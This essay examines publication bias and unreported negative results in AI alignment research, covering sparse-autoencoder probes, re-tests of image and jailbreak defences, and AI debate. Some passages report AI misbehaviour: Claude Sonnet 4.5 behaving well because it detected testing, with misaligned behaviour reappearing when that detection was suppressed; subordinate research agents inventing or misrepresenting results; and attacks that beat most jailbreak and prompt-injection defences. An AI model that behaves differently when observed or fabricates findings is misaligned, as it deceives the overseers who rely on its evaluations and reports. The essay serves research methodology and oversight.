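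One reader objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe in this comparison. The team probed the same layer for every task, although a model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers. A complicated concept might also consist of a hundred simple features, most of which a probe limited to 16 SAE features would miss, while an ordinary probe can combine any number of weak clues. One of the researchers doubted that trying more layers would change much but accepted the point in principle.

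### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task more relevant to safety. They trained probes to recognise harmful intent in requests to a chat model, using 4,046 examples that combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones only looked harmful, for instance because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections and used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

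The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. The team had predicted that SAE probes would do better on the unfamiliar data, because a probe built from a few real concepts should be more robust.

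The researchers suspected that their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had been trained on too little conversation, but further training on chat data closed only about half the performance gap. A linear probe trained on activations reconstructed by an SAE also did significantly worse on unfamiliar data, so the SAE was probably discarding information about harmful intent.

The linear probe performed so well that SAEs could not have beaten it. But the team would have been encouraged if SAEs had come close, and with five or more features the gap was often small. The result is therefore a modest failure on one task, and Smith and colleagues did not treat it as decisive by itself. It also gives the 113-dataset study only partly independent support, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, which relied mainly on the same model and family of SAEs.

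Other teams had found that SAEs performed worse than alternatives on different tasks. Farrell and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons by fixing the values of related SAE features, and found this less effective than existing methods. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested ways of steering a model's output in a chosen direction, and found that instructing the model in the prompt worked better than using SAEs. The tasks on which SAEs clearly beat baselines tended to be narrow, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are search patterns used in programming.

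The DeepMind team therefore cut back its basic research on SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It kept SAEs as a tool and expected them to remain useful for some problems, such as investigating puzzling behaviour in a model.

The team released its findings as informal notes on the Alignment Forum because it did not consider them a good fit for a paper. It had done the same with an earlier set of notes from Google DeepMind, which included negative results and replications that fell short of its standard for papers. One of these involved a training trick from Anthropic that did worse than the older method until the team modified it. A search limited to formal papers would therefore miss the harmful-intent result, although it became one of the best-known failures in the field. Reporting the result publicly does not seem to have hurt the team's standing. A moderator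 promoted the notes on the forum, partly because they reported negative results, though a less prominent team might have attracted less attention.

### Whether the test was fair to SAEs

Marks welcomed the experiment but disagreed about what had failed. Marks thought it tested whether classifiers are more reliable when they depend on few concepts. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts, as its designers intended, a probe using a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe.

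Marks also thought the results counted partly against interpretability as a whole. A linear probe used only as a classifier doesn't explain how the model works. If such a probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly, a monitoring team has less need for any method that explains the model, whether or not that method uses SAEs.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is the kind of thing a safety tool should detect, so doing worse than a linear probe still counts against SAEs. This is a good answer for someone choosing a monitor, but it doesn't explain why the SAEs did worse. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAEs had missed a concept the model uses, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe succeeded by combining many other concepts.

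Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people use the feature labels to decide what a probe is allowed to rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test on three tasks where SAE probes had generalised badly, using a language model to rank each probe's eight features by relevance. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature improved the score on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, all eight features seemed necessary. Three tasks are too few to settle the argument, but feature labels evidently carry some useful information.

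SAEs also helped the DeepMind team find flaws in its data. The harmful and harmless collections differed in formatting, such as how often requests ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect the brackets. The team noticed this because its SAE probes were easy to read, and then cleaned the data for every method. This hid some of the SAEs' advantage, because the linear probes might have learned the wrong pattern from the uncleaned data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary probes to find similar flaws in other datasets, once they knew to look. They say SAEs made finding the flaws considerably easier, but none of their performance scores measured that advantage.

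### What changed after the negative results

Google DeepMind's notes came almost a year and a half after Anthropic's 2023 paper. Later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the DeepMind team wrote that it had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and had made significant tactical errors. It had been improving reconstruction scores without knowing what level of error would be good enough, and it believed it would have learned faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks from the start. It now advised trying simple methods first and using SAEs mainly to discover things nobody had thought to look for.

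The same document describes a safety audit in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly because it detected that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this detection by changing the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The best method used a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

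*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that disagreements about the usefulness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often arose because studies used different tasks and baselines. In one benchmark on controlling which language a model answers in, the SAE method scored 42.3, while the same procedure applied to ordinary activations scored 84.5. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

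Other researchers began to question whether the usual scores measured anything SAEs had learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. On real language models, the paper compared trained SAEs with SAEs that stayed partly random.

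| Test | Trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Given these results, a paper that reports an interpretability score of 0.90 shows very little unless it also reports the score of a partly random SAE. Earlier papers that lacked this comparison may have presented an uninformative result as a success. The random-SAE results do not prove, however, that trained SAEs find nothing real.

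Negative results on SAEs can still be hard to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared interpretability methods on models trained to have odd habits. Its main results leave out SAEs because their output on ordinary prompts was too noisy to be useful. An appendix reports the SAE results and explains the omission, but someone who read only the main comparison would not learn that SAEs had performed poorly.

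Some researchers have moved on to other tools. Kantamneni helped lead the work in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In a test, AI agents with this tool beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its focus, from the long-term goal of fully decomposing models to uses that could help safety within 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate real misbehaviour and the worry that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Failed SAE tests may have contributed, but the shift is not clear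 evidence that they did.

### Were neurons the problem?

The case for SAEs depended on an earlier negative finding, that individual neurons are too muddled to study. Several teams challenged that finding in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with SAE features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples of muddled neurons. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both.

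Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It was the only such circuit the team showed or Cammarata ever saw, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. The field built years of work on this single case, fewer than the three positive papers that readers needed in Nissen's strict example.

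In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project the same year judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that in one much larger model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. The models, tools and definitions differ, so these figures do not measure how much neurons improved. Cammarata blames much of the earlier failure on weak tools and on flaws in the design of older networks. If that is right, researchers abandoned neurons partly because of failed attempts that were weak evidence about neurons themselves, just as a badly tuned experiment is weak evidence about a new machine learning method.

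In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic the same month, examined what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron became active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributed the name "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

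*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of leading models below 0.01%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in error. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons for each piece of text, compared with 37.9% for the smallest, but because it has many more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many. Larger models may therefore be sparser and still take more work to understand.

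Like SAEs, neurons must also outperform simple methods at useful tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The study also found that most of the "unlearning" methods it tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. A simple test of the model's answers could have missed this negative result for another safety technique.

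### Image defences that failed when others tested them

Researchers who work on image classifiers have long known that small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Many have proposed defences. The evidence for a defence is usually that its authors attacked it and failed, which is a kind of null result. They may simply not have tried hard enough. Other researchers have repeatedly tested published defences again:

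| Re-test | Defences tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* | 10 | All 10 failed |
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* | 9 | 6 failed completely and 1 partly |
| Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | 13 | All 13 failed |
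| Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* | More than 50 models | All but one were less robust than reported |

The nine defences in the 2018 paper came from a single conference, and the re-test appeared before the conference took place. The correction of SAEs took far longer, probably because breaking a defence is a positive result and makes a striking paper. The usual preference for positive results therefore helps to expose failed defences. Croce and Hein's tests also became part of a public leaderboard, which gave later authors a common standard to meet.

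Quick corrections of individual defences did not stop researchers from making the same mistake again. The 13 defences in the 2020 study failed even though their developers had tried to follow the recommended way of testing them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later found the same problem in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and hidden malicious instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

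These counts do not give a general failure rate. Tramèr's team chose its 13 defences partly because they made good teaching examples, and critics may prefer targets that look weak. The counts also omit defences that their own developers broke and never published. Similarly, we cannot tell from the published SAE results how many teams had already found that an SAE performed worse than a linear probe and did not report it.

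### Debate as an aid to human judges

Researchers published the failures of debate first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that the judge can supervise systems that know more than the judge does.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a simple version of debate with people in place of AI systems. Writers who had read a long passage argued for a correct or an incorrect answer to a question about it, and judges who had not read the full passage chose between the answers. The arguments did not help the judges, a result stated in the paper's title, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Showing judges well-chosen extracts from the passage did help. The team then added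 a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported a positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters could argue over several rounds and reveal short quotations from the passage. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% with neither the passage nor a debate.

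The positive studies changed both the debate and the comparison, so they do not overturn the null ones. Parrish's team tested whether arguments help at all, whereas Michael's tested whether an opponent helps people catch a misleading expert. Some of the 28-point gain in Khan's study may come from the quotations, since extracts alone had helped Parrish's judges. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. On every task, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when judge and debaters had the same information.

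Reading comprehension also differs from questions on which people already hold strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. Sceptical judges, who most needed correction, gained less from the debate than judges who started with mainstream beliefs.

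## How missing results could mislead the alignment field

Suppose ten teams each test a new tool for detecting deception in AI models. Each team has a 60% chance of finding a gain over the baseline if the tool helps, and a 10% chance of finding one by luck if it doesn't. Two teams publish gains, and the other eight publish nothing.

A reader who starts at even odds can work out how far to trust the tool. A gain is six times as likely if the tool helps (60% against 10%), so the two papers multiply the odds by 36. If they were all the evidence, the reader should be 97% confident. But suppose the other eight teams also ran the test and found no gain. A failure is 40% likely if the tool helps and 90% likely if it doesn't, so each one multiplies the odds by 4/9:

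odds that the tool helps = (0.6 / 0.1)² × (0.4 / 0.9)⁸ ≈ 36 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.055

A reader who knows about the failures should be only about 5% confident that the tool works. Both papers could be free of mistakes even if the tool is useless, because ten honest tests of a useless tool will produce two or more apparent gains about 26% of the time.

### What silence can mean

The 5% figure assumes that all eight silent teams ran the test and failed. Some may have lost funding or moved to another project before starting. The table shows how confident the reader should be if only some of the eight failed and the rest never ran the test.

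| Silent teams that found no gain | Probability that the tool helps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 6 | 22% |
| 8 | 5% |

Teams may also keep successes to themselves. Suppose all ten ran the test, and teams publish half of the gains they find and none of the failures. A team then stays silent 70% of the time if the tool helps and 95% of the time if it doesn't. Eight silent teams lower the odds that the tool helps from 36 to 1 to about 3 to 1, so the reader should be 76% confident. If teams publish two thirds of their gains, the odds fall back to roughly even. If teams decide whether to publish without regard to the result, their silence is uninformative and the reader should be 97% confident.

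The calculation also treats the teams as independent. Teams that share a model and code can all fail for the same reason, as may have happened in part with the tests of SAEs. In the extreme case where the eight failures count as only one, the reader should still be 94% confident.

### Overrated tools, repeated failures and crowded approaches

A reader who stops at 97% has overrated the tool, which could do harm if a company relies on it when deciding whether to release a model. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety researchers need stronger evidence than most AI researchers because they have to show that a harmful behaviour will not occur. One hidden counterexample can refute such a claim. If nine teams publish their failed attempts to break a safeguard, while a tenth breaks it and doesn't report it, readers will think the safeguard is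 sound when it isn't. Independent researchers have good reason to publish a break, as the re-tests of image defences showed, but the company that sells the safeguard may not.

Teams also repeat failures they haven't heard about. If the ten teams worked one after another and published everything, a first failure would lower a reader's confidence that the tool helps from 50% to 31%, and a third in a row would lower it to 8%. Most later teams would probably then choose something else. When nobody reports failures, all ten go ahead. Some of that repetition is useful, though. A tool that helps will fail its first test 40% of the time, so a field that gave up after one reported failure would abandon many good ideas. Such a tool will fail three times in a row only 6% of the time.

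Publication bias can also lead a field to put too much work into one approach, even if no particular method is overrated. Suppose 30 teams work on one approach and five on another, each team runs one test with a 60% chance of success, and only successes are published. On average, the first approach yields 18 published successes and the second yields three. Readers would correctly conclude that both work, but newcomers may think the first is more promising because it has more successes. If the 12 failures from the first approach and the two from the second were also public, newcomers could see that the success rates were equal.

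Alignment research is concentrated in a few topics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 34.9% were about interpretability, 19.3% about red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) and 18.2% about alignment training. Those shares don't show that any topic gets too much attention, since interpretability may deserve a third of the papers. Stronger evidence of excess comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which came to suspect that the field had put too much effort into SAEs.

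### Does foundational work have the same problem?

In 2026 the organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, asked for comments on their plans. One reader asked whether it would try to reduce publication bias by accepting papers based on their experimental design instead of their results. An organiser replied that this was probably a low priority given the cost. The journal would concentrate on foundational and conceptual work, which the organiser expected to be less vulnerable to the bias than experimental psychology or economics. The organiser added that preregistering such work would be a bit like preregistering papers in numerical mathematics, and asked to hear more from anyone who thought the alignment literature had a serious problem. The reader accepted the point about foundational work.

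The organiser is largely right about overrating in the case of proofs, because a correct proof stays correct however many other attempts failed, whereas a lucky experimental gain looks much worse once the failures are reported. But mathematicians can still waste months on an approach that someone else has already found doesn't work, and a run of published theorems can draw too many people to one research programme. The journal's planned scope also includes experiments that inform theory, and work on methods such as AI debate, where null results have already mattered.

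Another participant thought registered reports might be useful for expensive computational experiments. The discussion then turned to how authors could avoid one journal's preregistration requirement by submitting their unregistered experiments to journals without one. Compulsory preregistration is also awkward for exploratory research, where the plan changes every week.

Preregistration may be more necessary for cheap experiments than for expensive ones. Vaccaro (2026) lists the choices researchers make when they experiment on AI agents, such as which model to use, how to word the prompt and whether to redesign the study after seeing the outcome. Researchers can try dozens of versions at little cost, and few reporting norms require them to mention those versions. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for these studies and wants conferences, journals and funders to make it standard.

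### Scher's registry

Aaron Scher considered a more ambitious remedy in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans to a registry before running an experiment, and a linked venue would guarantee to publish the results, even if they were negative or neutral. Scher hoped this would help researchers coordinate and avoid redundant work. It might also give automated researchers the results of many thousands of small experiments, more than any person could read.

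Scher then listed difficulties with the registry. A failed project provides almost no evidence unless readers believe the team was competent, so somebody would have to review the submissions, and the people best able to do that probably have better uses for their time. Private work would stay out of the registry. Many researchers would have to join, but they may not find it worth the effort to write up a failure for a venue that few colleagues respect. Scher was also unsure how a registry would affect which projects researchers choose. It might stop everyone from trying the same bad idea first, or it might anchor them all on whatever others had registered.

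Scher concluded that the registry "doesn't seem like a very good idea", because of its costs and doubtful chance of success. Scher preferred cheaper measures, such as senior researchers publicly encouraging others to publish negative results, or small grants for writing them up.

Small grants may not achieve much, since the offer of free help in the economics registry study brought in no extra results. But those economists were several years past their projects, and a grant that arrived just as an experiment failed might work better.

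AI agents have since changed both sides of Scher's calculation. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents had developed methods for reducing ten kinds of alignment failure, and that the best of these outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Agents that run many experiments could directly use a large store of failed experiments, and software can automatically log the many failed experiments they produce. Those logs belong to whoever runs the agents, so the problem of private work remains.

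Agents may also reduce the work of writing up results. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results as the evidence came in. Seven of 11 people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking instead. But both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review. Subordinate agents also invented or misrepresented results five times, though a supervising agent caught every case. Two papers are too few to show how agents usually behave, and a registry of agents' reports would still need competent reviewers, which Scher thought a registry would lack.

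### Cheap posts and private research

Alignment researchers can already share failures easily by posting them on a forum, without having to satisfy a journal. Google DeepMind's team asked readers of its early notes on SAEs to treat the contents like an idea from a colleague at a lab meeting, and warned that some would be wrong. In one note, the team reported that it had run into several difficulties when trying to train SAEs on small artificial models, and now suspected that the models could not easily be made suitable. In another, it said it had adopted only one of several training changes recommended by Anthropic. A journal would be unlikely to publish either item alone, but each could save another team a few weeks.

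Informal posting helps less if only some teams do it. In the ten-team example, suppose a quarter of the failing teams post their results. A reader then sees two gains and two failures, and is 88% confident in the tool when 5% confidence is justified. If half of the failing teams post, the reader is 58% confident. Posts also vary in quality and are harder to search than papers. Even a short post takes time to write, because researchers must describe what they tried in enough detail for the failure to count as evidence.

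Companies do a large share of AI safety research and have stronger reasons than universities to withhold results. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, including 383 from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies increasingly keep findings internal, and that commercial incentives may discourage them from publicising results that could hurt a product.

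*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Researchers reportedly found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

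A company that conceals weaknesses in its methods makes the methods look better than they are. If it instead conceals a technique that works, outsiders will underrate the technique and may waste time on worse ones. Both are publication bias, but only the first resembles the familiar bias against null results. Outsiders who hear nothing from a company can't tell which it has concealed.

People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much of its safety work goes unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, who spent just over a year there (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*), wrote on leaving that most of it did. An OpenAI researcher replied in a later discussion that the company published most of its work on catastrophic risks, and that the unpublished work mostly concerned more practical problems. The researcher thought colleagues earned more credit for improving products than for writing papers.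 Someone else who had worked on such projects at OpenAI reported resistance to publishing them. These are a few people's impressions, and none of them gave a count.

Outside auditors often depend on the company they audit for access, so they may not be a way round its secrecy. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies tried to control what independent safety auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI said it made cuts to protect confidential information.

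### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some results stay private because they could help someone do harm. A detailed report that a safeguard fails may also explain how to get past it. This reason is much weaker for most failed methods, since an attacker gains little from learning that an SAE probe did worse than a linear one. Some people in the field go much further and argue that almost any insight about AI could speed up dangerous development, so alignment researchers should share their ideas only with colleagues they trust. If the field followed this advice, it would deliberately leave a great many results unpublished.

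Scher saw that a registry could make the problem worse if it left out dangerous topics, because a novice might find them by looking for the gaps. But Scher suspected that this argument was too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field. Researchers who preregister an experiment and never report it may also reveal that they found something dangerous.

Navaie proposes a middle course, in which a committee with at least one outside expert decides what to withhold. Researchers could publish everything, remove the sensitive details, share the material only with vetted people, or delay its release. Whenever they withheld something, a public log would record the kind of material, who approved the decision, and when it would be reconsidered. Others could challenge the decision before a new committee.

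This would not remove Scher's worry, since even a log entry is a hint. But a vague entry reveals much less than an abandoned registration with a full experimental plan. The log would also let outsiders count the studies that researchers withheld as hazardous, and stop them from mistaking those studies for failures.

### Looking for a measured rate

Nobody appears to have measured how many alignment results go unpublished, or whether failures go unpublished more often than successes. The closest attempt is Navaie's audit of eight influential papers. All eight scored 0 out of 2 for full reporting, which includes reporting failures alongside successes. In a separate pilot of ten papers, only one met the standard for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its central claim.

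These scores are weak evidence about unpublished results. The full-reporting score also covers funding disclosures and arrangements for correcting errors, so a zero could have several causes. One person coded the pilot, and the 95% interval around its 10% figure runs from 2% to 40%. The absence of independent checks is partly a matter of timing, because other teams usually replicate a paper after it is published, too late for the paper to cite them. Above all, an audit of published papers can't count the experiments that never led to a paper. Navaie describes the pilot as a test of whether the scoring system is usable, and plans a larger study of at least 30 papers.

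Following up on funded projects is one way to look for missing results. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up 23 grants from a fund that supports AI safety and related causes, at least two years after the awards. Eleven projects had done as well as expected or better, and six had done worse. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The success rate is 65% if these last six are left out and 48% if they all count as failures.

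Neither figure measures how often experiments get published. Some of the grants went to other kinds of projects, such as a YouTube channel and a community centre in Moscow, and Sempere relied on brief searches. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants with no visible results, a few had produced work that was unpublished or just hard to find. Sempere also kept most of the individual assessments private, partly because publicly calling a project a failure could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk.

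A proper study of this bias could start with grant proposals to test alignment methods, collected from several funders and at least three years old. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which organises about 800 links and tracks ideas that didn't work out, would help investigators find public results. It would be a poor starting list, because it would miss projects that left no public trace.

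The investigators would search for each planned test in papers, appendices and forum posts, then ask the grantees about any they couldn't find. They would need to distinguish tests that found a gain from those that found none, were inconclusive or were never run. As in the economics registry, many planned tests may never have been run, and counting those as hidden failures would badly exaggerate the bias. Grantees should also be able to answer "confidential" or "hazardous" without giving details. Publishing only the totals would avoid the harm to individuals that Sempere worried about.

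Getting replies would be the hardest part. *BITSS AM 2026 slides* (2026), a presentation of the economics registry study, reports that the more intensive requests to authors helped explain only 28% of that file drawer. Funders have more influence over researchers than an outside surveyor does, and they could require a short final report with the result of every planned test as a condition of future grants. Company research would still be missing, but companies could release yearly counts of safety tests run, gains found and results published without describing their methods.

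The study would also have to be much larger than Sempere's. If researchers publish 80% of gains and 50% of failures, the study would need about 40 finished tests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 80% and 65%, it would need about 140 of each.

Readers who knew those publication rates could calculate how much a missing result should change their confidence. Suppose the study found that researchers publish 80% of gains and 30% of failures. In the ten-team example, a team would publish nothing 40% of the time if the tool helps and 65% if it doesn't, so each unpublished result would lower the odds that the tool helps by a factor of about 1.6. A reader who saw two published gains, and knew that the other eight teams had run the test but published nothing, should be about 43% confident that the tool helps.
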